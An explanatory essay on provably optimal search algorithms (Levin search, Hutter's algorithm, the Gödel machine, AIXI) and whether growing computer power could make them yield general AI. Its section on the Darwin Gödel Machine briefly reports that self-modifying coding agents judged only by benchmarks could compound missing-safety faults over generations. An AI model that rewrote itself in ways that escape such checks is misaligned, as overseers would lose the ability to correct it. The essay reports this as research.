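# Provably optimal algorithms and general intelligence: what growing computer power can and cannot buy

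## The argument from growing computer power, and the terms it uses

An algorithm is provably optimal when a mathematical proof rules out any method that beats it by more than a fixed amount as problems grow. Most of these proofs concern narrow tasks, such as sorting a list. A few cover every problem whose solutions a computer can check, or every environment that a computer could simulate, which makes their algorithms candidates, at least in theory, for general intelligence. Nobody uses these algorithms in their full form, because the fixed amount in the proofs is astronomically large.

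Computers have grown exponentially more powerful for decades. Moore's law, the best-known summary of that growth, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth raises the question of whether better hardware will eventually make the optimal algorithms practical without any further insight.

### An exchange from 2012

Readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, debated the argument from growing computer power in 2012, after the researcher Stuart Armstrong posted *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*. His weakest argument in favour was "Moore's Law hence AI!", and he quoted three writers who came close to making it. Hans Moravec supposed in 1977 that hardware equal to a human brain would be affordable within ten years and that software would keep pace. In 1993, Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence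 within thirty years, largely because of the hardware trend. A writer named Eder reasoned in 1994 that the brain had about a million times the power of a computer, that a million is about twenty doublings, and that computers would therefore catch up in about forty years. The arithmetic is correct, but Armstrong complained that such forecasters hardly ever explain why a machine with the memory and speed of a brain would be intelligent.

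One commenter defended the argument by supplying the missing piece. The software already exists, on this view, in algorithms such as time-bounded AIXI, a computable relative of AIXI, which Yudkowsky (2015) described as an ideal agent with infinite computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Past some threshold of hardware, even today's algorithms would produce general AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

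1. People already know an algorithm that would act with general intelligence on a large enough computer.
2. The computation that this algorithm needs is a fixed, finite amount, even if nobody ever improves the algorithm.
3. The computation available to people keeps growing, and grows exponentially.
4. That growth will last until it reaches the amount in premise 2.

General AI is then only a matter of time.

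The conclusion follows from the four premises. The commenter acknowledged that premise 4 is an assumption ("If it continues"), but also claimed that any consistent improvement in hardware would be enough, exponential or not. That claim is too strong. A computation budget that grows by the same amount every year eventually passes any finite number, but one whose yearly gains keep halving does not, because gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2, even if they continue forever.

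The first objection in the thread was that a few more orders of magnitude would not beat "combinatorial explosion". The commenter had a good answer. For a given task even an explosive cost stays where it is while hardware improves, so the gap can only narrow, and what remains open is how many doublings it takes to close. The next reply shifted ground, from the speed of growth to its ceiling:

5. The cost of an AIXI-like search grows combinatorially, and a few steps of combinatorial growth dwarf "mere exponential growth".
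6. The visible universe can supply only a limited amount of computation, even at the greatest efficiency that theory allows.
7. A reasonable AIXI-like algorithm would probably need more than that.

If so, premise 4 is false and the other three do not matter. Premise 5 matters less than it seems to, because however steeply the required computation rises, hardware has to reach only one point on the curve. The argument depends mainly on premises 6 and 7, and the reply gives no figure for the computing capacity of the universe or the amount of computation the algorithm needs.

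A weaker claim about hardware holds whichever side is right. Another comment in the thread quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as saying that more computing power makes the design problem easier because people can search larger spaces of programs and can settle for less efficient programs, of which there are more. The response was that this is trivially true and does little to predict when the problem will be solved. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter on the prospect of an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise of AI far beyond human ability), likewise declined to assume that Moore's law would continue or that hardware determines progress in software.

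The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described the mood of those years (quoted in Willison 2024). Around 2011, algorithms looked like the main limit, and he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times as large. The paper on GPT-3, a 2020 language model, changed his view because it presented a system that got better at many practical tasks when its makers trained a larger one. This is evidence for Legg's claim rather than for premise 1, because GPT-3 comes with no proof of optimality and nobody found it by running through all possible programs.

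### Running time and the constant that big-O leaves out

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an answer. For example, one algorithm finds a name in an alphabetical list by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the size *n* of its input. This method finds one name among a million in about 20 steps, while reading from the top can take a million.

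Computer scientists usually state running times in big-O notation, which describes how the time grows with the input size n and ignores constant factors and slower-growing terms. A running time f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. For example, a method that takes 3n² + 10n steps is O(n²), because 3n² + 10n ≤ 4n² for every n ≥ 10, so c = 4 and n₀ = 10 satisfy the definition. The constant c can be as large as needed. A method that takes a billion times n steps is therefore O(n) and ranks ahead of one that takes n² steps, even though it is slower for every n below a billion.

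The theorems behind premise 1 make full use of this freedom. An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if it stays within a fixed factor, or a fixed sum, of the best possible method as problems grow, however large that factor or sum may be. A method that first spends 2¹⁰⁰ steps on preparation and then runs as fast as the best method therefore counts as asymptotically optimal. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the speed of the first "exascale" supercomputers, would need 40,000 years for the preparation. Someone who has proved premise 1 may thus know nothing useful about the amount in premise 2 except that it is finite.

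### Exponential and super-exponential cost

An algorithm's running time grows exponentially when each extra unit of problem size multiplies it by a fixed factor. Trying every setting of *n* on/off switches takes 2ⁿ trials, so each extra switch doubles the work. Growth is super-exponential when the multiplier itself keeps growing. A courier comparing every order of visiting *n* addresses must check n! routes (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n), so adding the thirtieth address multiplies the work by 30.

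| n | 2ⁿ | n! |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 2.7 × 10³² |

A computer that runs a billion trials a second can try every setting of 30 switches in about one second. Trying every order of 20 addresses would take it 77 years, and trying every order of 30 would take about 600,000 times the age of the universe.

### Program length and Kolmogorov complexity

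For the algorithms in premise 1, the size that matters most is the length of a program. Measuring it requires a machine for the program to run on, and the standard choice is an idealised one. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine. Given a description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, it produces the same output. A laptop imitates another machine in the same way when it emulates an old games console, but with finite memory.

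Program length is the number of bits needed to write a program in a given language. In Python, the line `print("01"*500000)` prints a million digits, alternately 0 and 1. The line has 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits each. There are 2ˡ strings of *l* bits, so the time needed to search them without any guide to which to try first grows exponentially with *l*. A program of 100 characters is one of 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴¹, strings of that length.

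The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal machine. For the million alternating digits it is tiny. For the record of a million coin tosses it is almost certainly close to a million bits, because there are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of a given length has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. The choice of machine changes the complexity by at most a constant, because adding an interpreter of fixed length lets a program for one machine run on another.

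No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that longer program would itself be a description of the string, and far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being above a million bits.

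Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure running time. The shortest program for a task may be hopelessly slow even when a somewhat longer one is fast. So premise 2 depends on two unknowns, which are how long a program for general intelligence has to be and how much time it has to run before anyone can tell that it works.

### Two confusions about growth

Both sides of the 2012 exchange used the word "exponential", but for different relationships. Computing power grows exponentially with time, while the number of steps in a search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If computing power doubles every two years and a blind search takes 2ⁿ steps, the largest *n* within reach rises by one every two years. Neither commenter mentioned that this growth is linear, though both could have used the point. It undercuts the idea that exponential growth is fast enough for anything, and it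 also explains why the gap for a single fixed problem keeps closing.

The other confusion concerns "combinatorial". People often say "combinatorial explosion" for perfectly ordinary exponential growth. A chess program that follows every line of play faces about 35 legal moves at each turn, hence 35ᵈ lines at a depth of *d* moves, and that is exponential in *d*. The reply of 2012 set combinatorial growth against "mere" exponential growth and so must have meant something faster. There is scholarly precedent for the stronger sense. *The TAP equation* (2022), a paper that models how new things arise from combinations of existing ones, finds growth "much faster than exponential". Even there the two axes need care. Ten things have 1,024 subsets, which is exponential in the number of things. If every subset became a new thing, the next round would start from over a thousand of them, with more than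 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and it is this repetition over time that outruns every exponential. (The model's constants damp the larger combinations.)

Premise 5 is wrong in the stronger sense, at least for program length, because time-bounded AIXI has to deal with about 2ˡ candidate programs, which is plain exponential growth. This correction does little to help the optimist's case, since the size of the exponent matters far more than whether growth is exponential or super-exponential. Thirty factorial is about 2¹⁰⁸, so the courier's super-exponential problem with thirty addresses needs 108 doublings, whereas a plain exponential search for one 800-bit program needs 800.

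The quarrel is a good deal older than LessWrong. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in the *Lighthill Report*, assessed AI research for the Science Research Council, which funded much of British science. The opening survey was the work of James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had spent two months on the subject, and he singled out one general cause for the field's disappointments: researchers had not reckoned with the combinatorial explosion. He meant the growth in the number of ways to group the elements of a body of knowledge as that body gets larger. (His definition covers both kinds of growth. Ten elements have 1,024 subsets, but there are 115,975 ways to divide them into separate groups, and only the second count is super-exponential.)

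His example from theorem proving is close to the argument of 2012. Logicians had proved that every valid statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematics, has a proof, so a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find one for any valid statement. This guarantee raised great hopes in the 1950s and early 1960s. By 1972, Lighthill wrote, the people most involved blamed the explosion for "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". But a proof that brute force is hopeless for some task does not rule out other methods. Lighthill, who judged methods better than goals, thought that machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach and that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. Computers now do both routinely, without exhaustive search.

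John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, made much the same point in his reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some of them had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. But in chess, experiments had shown that the procedures for choosing which lines of play to examine mattered even more than the formula for evaluating the final positions. A programmer who improves those procedures reduces the amount of computation that premise 2 holds fixed, and can do so on the same computer.

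## Searching through all programs and all proofs

Premise 1 of the 2012 argument claims that people already know an algorithm that would act with general intelligence on a large enough computer. The algorithms behind that claim descend from Leonid Levin's simple idea of running every possible program and keeping whatever works. Levin worked in Moscow alongside Andrei Kolmogorov, for whom Kolmogorov complexity is named.

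### Levin's universal search

*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) deals with problems in which, given some data x, the task is to find an answer y that passes a quick test. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is another such problem. Trying every possible answer solves all of these problems, but it takes exponential time. Levin wrote that mathematicians believed nothing much faster was possible but that nobody had proved it, and nobody has since.

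Most of the two-page paper concerns a different result, that a fast method for any one of six particular problems would yield a fast method for all the others. A single sentence, given without proof, states that every search problem has an optimal algorithm, one that takes the least possible time up to a constant factor and a modest added term. In a written version of a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalled that Kolmogorov had found this kind of optimality too abstract. Levin published only after he ran into trouble with the Communist authorities and friends urged him to print everything while he still could.

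Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, writes the method out as a loop:

1. Set a budget of t steps, starting with t = 2.
2. Go through all programs of up to log₂ t bits, and run each program of l bits for at most t × 2⁻ˡ steps.
3. Whenever a program prints an answer, check it, and stop if it is correct.
4. If no program has succeeded, double t and go back to step 2.

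Short programs therefore get most of the time, and each extra bit halves a program's share:

| Budget t | Steps for a 1-bit program | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The shares must not add up to more than the budget. They would if every string of bits counted as a program, because the strings 0 and 1 alone would use up the whole budget. The method therefore needs a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. If 0 is a program in such a language, every other program starts with 1. A fraction 2⁻ˡ of all infinite bit sequences begin with a given program of l bits, and no sequence begins with two different programs. The fractions therefore sum to at most 1, which is known as Kraft's inequality.

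To bound the search time, suppose a program p of l bits solves the problem in s steps, including the time to check its answer. If all programs ran in parallel, p would receive one step in every 2ˡ, so it would finish by the time the whole search had taken 2ˡ × s steps. The loop is slightly slower because it restarts each program in every round. Program p succeeds in the first round whose budget t is at least 2ˡ × s. Since budgets double, t is less than 2 × 2ˡ × s, and all the rounds up to and including this one take less than 2t steps together. The total is therefore below 4 × 2ˡ × s. Chedid gives half this figure, which assumes that the last budget is exactly enough. For example, a 3-bit program that needs 5 steps succeeds when the budget reaches 64, and by then the search has used at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps, within the limit of 160.

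The search works even if nobody knows p or knows that it exists. The bound holds for every solver, so the solver with the best combination of length and running time sets the limit, and a short, slow program can be better than a long, fast one. The search checks every answer, which rules out nonsense, and it stops programs that would run forever when their time runs out.

Chedid mentions that if P = NP, the loop above is already a fast method in the big-O sense. P = NP means roughly that whenever a computer can check answers quickly, it can also find them quickly. Some program of fixed length would then find them quickly, and universal search is guaranteed to be slower than that program by only a constant factor. A programmer could write the loop today in a dozen lines without knowing whether it was fast.

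### What the factor 2ˡ costs

Suppose the best solver for some problem is 100 bits long and takes a million steps, including the check. The bound is then 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁶, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 billion years, three times the age of the universe. It could run the solver alone in a trillionth of a second. A 100-bit program is only about 12 characters of ordinary text, shorter than the line of Python that prints a million alternating digits.

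Levin's time-bounded complexity, Kt, combines length and running time in one number. The Kt of an answer is the smallest value of l + log₂ T over all programs that produce it, where l is the program's length and T is its running time, including the check. For the solver in the example, this sum is 100 + 20 = 120. Universal search generates every answer with a Kt of up to k in about 2ᵏ steps. Length matters much more than running time, since adding twenty bits to a program raises the sum as much as slowing it down a millionfold. Kt also applies to a single problem, so one can ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's last theorem, rather than proofs in general.

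Every bit the programming language wastes doubles the running time, which Levin calls the "big catch". Changing the language alters Kolmogorov complexity by only a constant, which theorists normally ignore, but here a constant of ten bits multiplies the running time by about a thousand.

Researchers disagree about how large the factor has to be. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) writes in *Gödel Machines* that it is typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which corresponds to a solver of more than 3,300 bits, or a little over 400 characters. Levin doubts that it must be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, he argues, and yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing built in. This is better evidence that good guessing is possible than that a search starting from nothing would take little computation. Mathematicians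 start with years of training and their predecessors' work, and what they still have to find may be short only because they have already learned so much.

Asymptotic optimality does not capture differences of this kind. Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, discusses a cruder search from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. It numbers all programs and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second step of those left over, and so on. Program 100 gets only one step in 2¹⁰⁰, far fewer than it would get from a search that allots time by length, since its number takes only seven bits to write. But the better search is itself a program on the list, so the crude search runs it too and is slower only by the constant factor 2ᵏ, where k is the better search's number. The two methods are therefore equally good by the asymptotic standard,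 even if k is a million and the factor has about 300,000 digits.

### Hutter's algorithm: checking the program instead of the answer

Many problems have no quick way to check a proposed answer. The only ways Hutter knew to confirm the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) took about as long as the fastest way to multiply them, so checking one candidate after another would take longer than computing the product. The difficulty is more basic for an agent that has to act in the world. Schmidhuber observes that finding out how well one way of behaving works can take the agent's entire life, which leaves no time to test a second.

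Hutter gets round this by checking programs rather than answers. The user supplies a precise specification of the problem, for instance a slow program that is known to be correct. The algorithm then searches for proofs that some other program always gives the same output and never exceeds a stated time limit. Three processes run side by side:

- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system of logic, shortest first. When a valid proof shows that a program p is equivalent to the specification and that its running time on any input x is at most tₚ(x), process A adds p and its time limit to a list.
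- Process B also gets 10%. It works out the time limits of the listed programs for the input at hand, dividing its time among them by length as universal search does, and records the program with the lowest limit so far.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the currently best program for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever process B has recorded a better one. As soon as a program finishes, process C prints the result and stops everything.

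For every program p that has such a proof, the whole procedure takes at most

5 · tₚ(x) + dₚ · (time to compute tₚ(x)) + cₚ

steps on input x. The constants dₚ and cₚ depend on p but not on x. Since the bound applies to all provably correct programs at once, it applies to the best of them.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Each of its runs is twice as long as the one before, so the run that succeeds may take up to twice the time limit. The earlier runs together can take as much again, which brings the total to four times the limit. Process C has only 80% of the computer, and 4 divided by 0.8 is 5. Giving it a larger share brings the factor close to 4 but increases the two constants.

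The constants come from the searches. If p is l bits long, the program that computes its time limit is m bits long, and the proof is b bits long, then

- dₚ = 40 · 2ˡ⁺ᵐ
- cₚ = 40 · 2ᵇ⁺¹ · O(b²)

There are fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ proofs of up to b bits, and checking one takes on the order of b² steps. Process A runs at a tenth of full speed, which gives a factor of 10, and a further factor of 4 covers the delay before process C uses what A and B have found.

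For a proof of 1,000 bits, 40 · 2¹⁰⁰¹ is about 8.6 × 10³⁰². If checking each proof takes b² = 10⁶ steps, cₚ is about 10³⁰⁹. Even if checking a proof took a single step, the computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 10²⁷⁷ years. A thousand bits is only 125 characters, and fully formal proofs that a program is correct are rarely that short. The other constant, dₚ, is about 6 × 10⁶¹ with 100 bits each for the program and its time limit.

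Hutter's bound still improves on Levin's in one respect. Hutter's algorithm adds a huge number to the running time of the best solver, while universal search multiplies that running time by a huge number on every input. The proofs do not depend on the input, so process A can resume where it stopped when the next input arrives, and the cₚ steps are needed only once. But for a single run with a 1,000-bit proof, the factor of 5 describes the total running time only if the best program needs roughly 10³⁰⁹ steps or more.

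Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that takes c · n^2.81 for some constant c. Given only the schoolbook method as its specification, Hutter's algorithm would match Strassen's to within a factor of 5, plus the constants. It would also match an undiscovered method that takes d · n² log n steps, if one exists and has a proof. According to Hutter, people did not use Strassen's method in practice because c is so large that the schoolbook method is faster at every practical size. He concedes that his own constants are far worse. He avoids big-O notation wherever he can because 10⁴² = O(1), and suggests that readers could take his whole paper as "another O() warning".

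Hutter expects that clever theorem provers would shrink the constants by doing better than a blind search through all proofs. This is plausible, but what they could find and how quickly would then depend on the prover. He also mentions special proof formats that allow exponentially faster checking, and speculates that they might reduce the constants to their logarithms, which would turn 10³⁰⁹ into about a thousand. It is hard to see how they could, because nearly all of cₚ comes from the number of candidate proofs and very little from the time needed to check each one.

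Chedid goes further and claims a variant whose running time is only b² times that of the best provable program, up to a constant, where b is the length of the proof in bits. This bound has no exponential term only because the derivation assumes that the search stops with a budget no larger than the program's time limit. With a budget of t, the search can write only t × 2⁻ᵇ characters of the proof, so it cannot write the whole proof until the budget reaches b × 2ᵇ, which is about 10³⁰⁴ steps for a 1,000-bit proof.

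Even with small constants, the algorithm would not establish premise 1. It applies to problems that someone can specify exactly, and Hutter says it does not help at all with poorly specified ones. Nobody has written down general intelligence as a function with one correct output for each input.

### Problems that have no fastest program

Some problems have no fastest algorithm. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for any speed-up, however large, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that much on all but finitely many inputs. For example, the new program's running time can be at most the base-2 logarithm of the original's, so that where the original takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the new one takes at most 100. The new program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. Running times on any particular input do not shrink to nothing, because each program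 may be slower than the one before it on a finite set of inputs, and these sets can keep growing.

The problems in Blum's proof are artificial, and the theorem does not show that any everyday task lacks a fastest program. It does rule out a proof that every problem has one, which Hutter's title would require if read without qualification. Hutter avoids the contradiction by counting only programs that come with a proof of correctness and of a time limit. On a problem of Blum's kind, there are faster and faster programs without such proofs, and his algorithm excludes them. "Fastest" therefore means fastest among the programs that a given formal system can prove correct. This restriction may matter little for ordinary, well-specified problems, because people usually want a proof anyway.

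Hutter's algorithm does not belong to the class of algorithms it is compared with. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the formal system cannot prove the algorithm correct. The algorithm's answers are right only if the system never proves a falsehood, so a proof of the algorithm's correctness would also prove the system consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Showing that the algorithm is correct therefore requires reasoning from outside the system.

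Blum's large speed-ups cannot happen for problems whose answers are quick to check, because universal search is already at most a constant factor slower than any other algorithm. The size of that constant remains an open question. In his talk slides, *How do we succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2021) asks whether every algorithm for the hardest of these problems can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of inputs, or whether there is an algorithm that cannot be sped up this way.

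Hutter also concludes that a fast program for a task need not be long. One can give Hutter's algorithm the shortest program that provably does the task, however slow, as its specification. The combination is longer only by a fixed amount, and it is as fast as any provable program, up to the factor of 5 and the constants. The code need not contain special tricks for speed, because the computer can rediscover them while it runs. Premise 1 therefore does not require anyone to write a long program, but with a short one, the work of finding the tricks shifts from the programmer to the computer and adds to cₚ.

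### The Gödel machine

Levin's and Hutter's searches never improve. However long they run, they go through candidates in the order the programmer set at the start. Schmidhuber proposed to remove this restriction with the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever people know about the environment, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go (for instance, the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life). The proof searcher tries short programs that write proofs, dividing time among them as universal search does. A long proof with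 a simple pattern can therefore turn up early, because a short program can write it. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program at a particular moment has higher utility than keeping the current code. Schmidhuber calls this statement the target theorem. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may then replace everything else.

The machine accepts the first rewrite it can prove is better than keeping its current code. Keeping the current code means continuing the search, with all the better rewrites that the search might find later, so the proof already accounts for the possibility of missing a bigger gain by accepting a small one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, in the sense that starting it at once is worth more than waiting for another.

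This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the available time and memory, and the machine's initial proof searcher. If the axioms misdescribe the world, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. If it finds no proof that a rewrite is useful, it keeps its original solver, however bad, and the theorem still holds. The theorem rules out only rewrites that would have been better postponed, judged by the machine's own utility function and axioms.

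Some useful rewrites have no proof, and Schmidhuber says that even a machine with unlimited resources must ignore them. This does not trouble him because, he argues, people could do little with such rewrites either. That defence is weak, because engineers often adopt changes that worked in trials without any proof that they will keep working.

The Gödel machine is attractive for the argument about computing power mainly because it could, in principle, eliminate the huge constants. A proof that some subroutine of the searcher can run twice as fast may be short, and the machine keeps the speedup for the rest of its life. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with an asymptotically optimal method that needs an enormous preparation phase, in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A short proof shows that it is better to abandon the preparation and press the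 lever. But the machine has to find its first proof with the searcher it was given, and that search itself takes exponential time. The theorem sets no limit on how long the search can last. For realistic software in a realistic environment, the proof would have to cover the whole program's effects on everything the utility function depends on.

Schmidhuber was nonetheless optimistic about the timing. In *The New AI* (2003), he wrote that the asymptotic optimality of Levin's and Hutter's methods was perhaps no more than an academic exercise, but that thanks to faster hardware, the time had come for optimal search in the space of algorithms. He guessed that a radical change would come by 2015, calling the guess naive and speculative, and was confident that any such change would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like the Gödel machine's. The big change in AI during those years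 came from neural networks, which are trained by adjusting their internal numbers step by step on large amounts of data, without any proofs about the adjustments.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

More than twenty years after Schmidhuber's proposal, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does rewrite its own code, by giving up the proofs. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Extra tools don't always help a programming assistant, for example, because a testing tool made for one set-up can confuse it in another. So they judge each new version by its test score instead.

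The system consists of coding agents. Each agent is a Python program built around a large language model, which decides what to do next and writes the code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. From there, the system repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, but leaving every agent some chance.
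2. The parent's model goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if the score is lower than its parent's.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 of these cycles on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of tasks from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The scores rose as follows:

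| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (sample of tasks) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (sample of 50 tasks) | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot (all tasks) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The successful changes were practical. Agents began viewing files by line instead of whole, replacing particular strings instead of rewriting the file, and making several attempts at a task, from which a model chose the best.

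Two comparison runs support the design. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents never improved the process of changing them, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest version, and one bad change made later progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have thrown those ancestors away.

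The gains also carried over to language models that played no part in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the SWE-bench run, the first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. With o3-mini the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that run, which was twice the first agent's score. These results are better evidence of real improvement than the headline scores, which come partly from choosing the luckiest of many agents on a limited set of tasks. The headline Polyglot score fell from 38.0% to 30.7% when the best agent was tested on the full benchmark, as one would expect if luck had played some part.

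The system gives up any guarantee about a change beyond the tests that the change has been through. A Gödel machine with true axioms never makes a rewrite that it would have done better to postpone. The Darwin Gödel Machine can keep a harmful change that the tests miss, and it can settle on a design that no small modification improves, even if a very different one would be far better. Zhang and colleagues keep the archive to reduce this second risk, but it does not remove it. They also assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is better at modifying itself. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the resulting fault worse with each generation. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

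Self-improvement in this system is also narrower than in Schmidhuber's design, because the language model inside each agent and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed. On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as well as the best openly available human-designed agent that the benchmark's maintainers had verified, but worse than the best closed systems. One run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model usage fees.

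Still, 80 candidates is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in a blind search through thousand-bit programs. The language model makes the difference because it has learned from a great deal of human code and proposes changes that are likely to make sense. So the experiment offers little support for the idea that hardware alone will bring optimal search within reach. The count of 80 also leaves out the computation used to train the model.

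Other systems can change more of themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent, which preceded the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the more recent Hyperagents can modify the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the Darwin Gödel Machine's successors, moves back towards Schmidhuber's idea in a different way. It judges an agent by all the agents descended from it, as a substitute for proving that a change will still be worthwhile after counting all the later changes that build on it.

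## AIXI and its time-bounded version

The search through proofs in the previous section needs an exact specification of the problem, and nobody has one for intelligent behaviour. AIXI, the agent described in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), needs only a stream of rewards. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and acts to collect as much reward as it can. Its design combines a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with the standard theory of planning under uncertainty.

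### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's method predicts how a sequence will continue, and assumes only that a computer could simulate the sequence's source. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far. A program of l bits gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal prior, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), gives a string x the probability

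ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where l(p) is the length of p. To predict the next bit, the method compares ξ for x followed by 0 with ξ for x followed by 1. Suppose the data are about a million digits, alternately 0 and 1. One program prints alternating digits for ever. Another switches to printing only zeros after the last digit seen, and it needs about 20 extra bits to specify where the switch comes. Its weight is about a million times smaller, so the method expects the alternation to continue.

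Solomonoff also proved a limit on the method's total error. Let μ be the true source, which may involve chance, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The expected squared difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to the next bit, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is less than ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, this limit is about 693 (leaving out the constant), so over a million predictions the expected squared difference averages less than 0.0007.

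The proof relies on μ being one of the explanations in the mixture ξ, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). As a result, ξ assigns any data at least that fraction of the probability that μ assigns. Each prediction in which ξ does worse than μ tends to lower the ratio of ξ's probability to μ's. Because this ratio cannot fall below the weight of μ, the total error is bounded.

Hutter also bounds the number of mistakes. If a predictor that knows μ makes E mistakes, a predictor based on ξ makes at most H + √(4EH + H²) more, where H is about 0.69 · K(μ). If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and E is a million, the bound is about 53,000 extra mistakes, or 5% of E, and this percentage shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Using a different universal machine changes K(μ) by at most a constant, so the choice of machine makes little difference in the long run.

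These limits apply to the amount of data and ignore computing time. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, regards this separation as key to the theory and illustrates it with the RSA cipher, whose public key is the product of two secret primes. The instruction "find the two primes, then decrypt the message" is a short program, so an agent using the universal prior needs very little data to learn it, but running it on a large key would take impractically long.

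### Planning with the universal prior

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it performs an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. A program q for the environment takes the actions as input and outputs the percepts. If the agent's life lasts m cycles, its action in cycle k is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

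with

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−l(q)), summed over all programs q that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) is the combined weight of all environment programs that fit the agent's past and one possible future.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward in that future.
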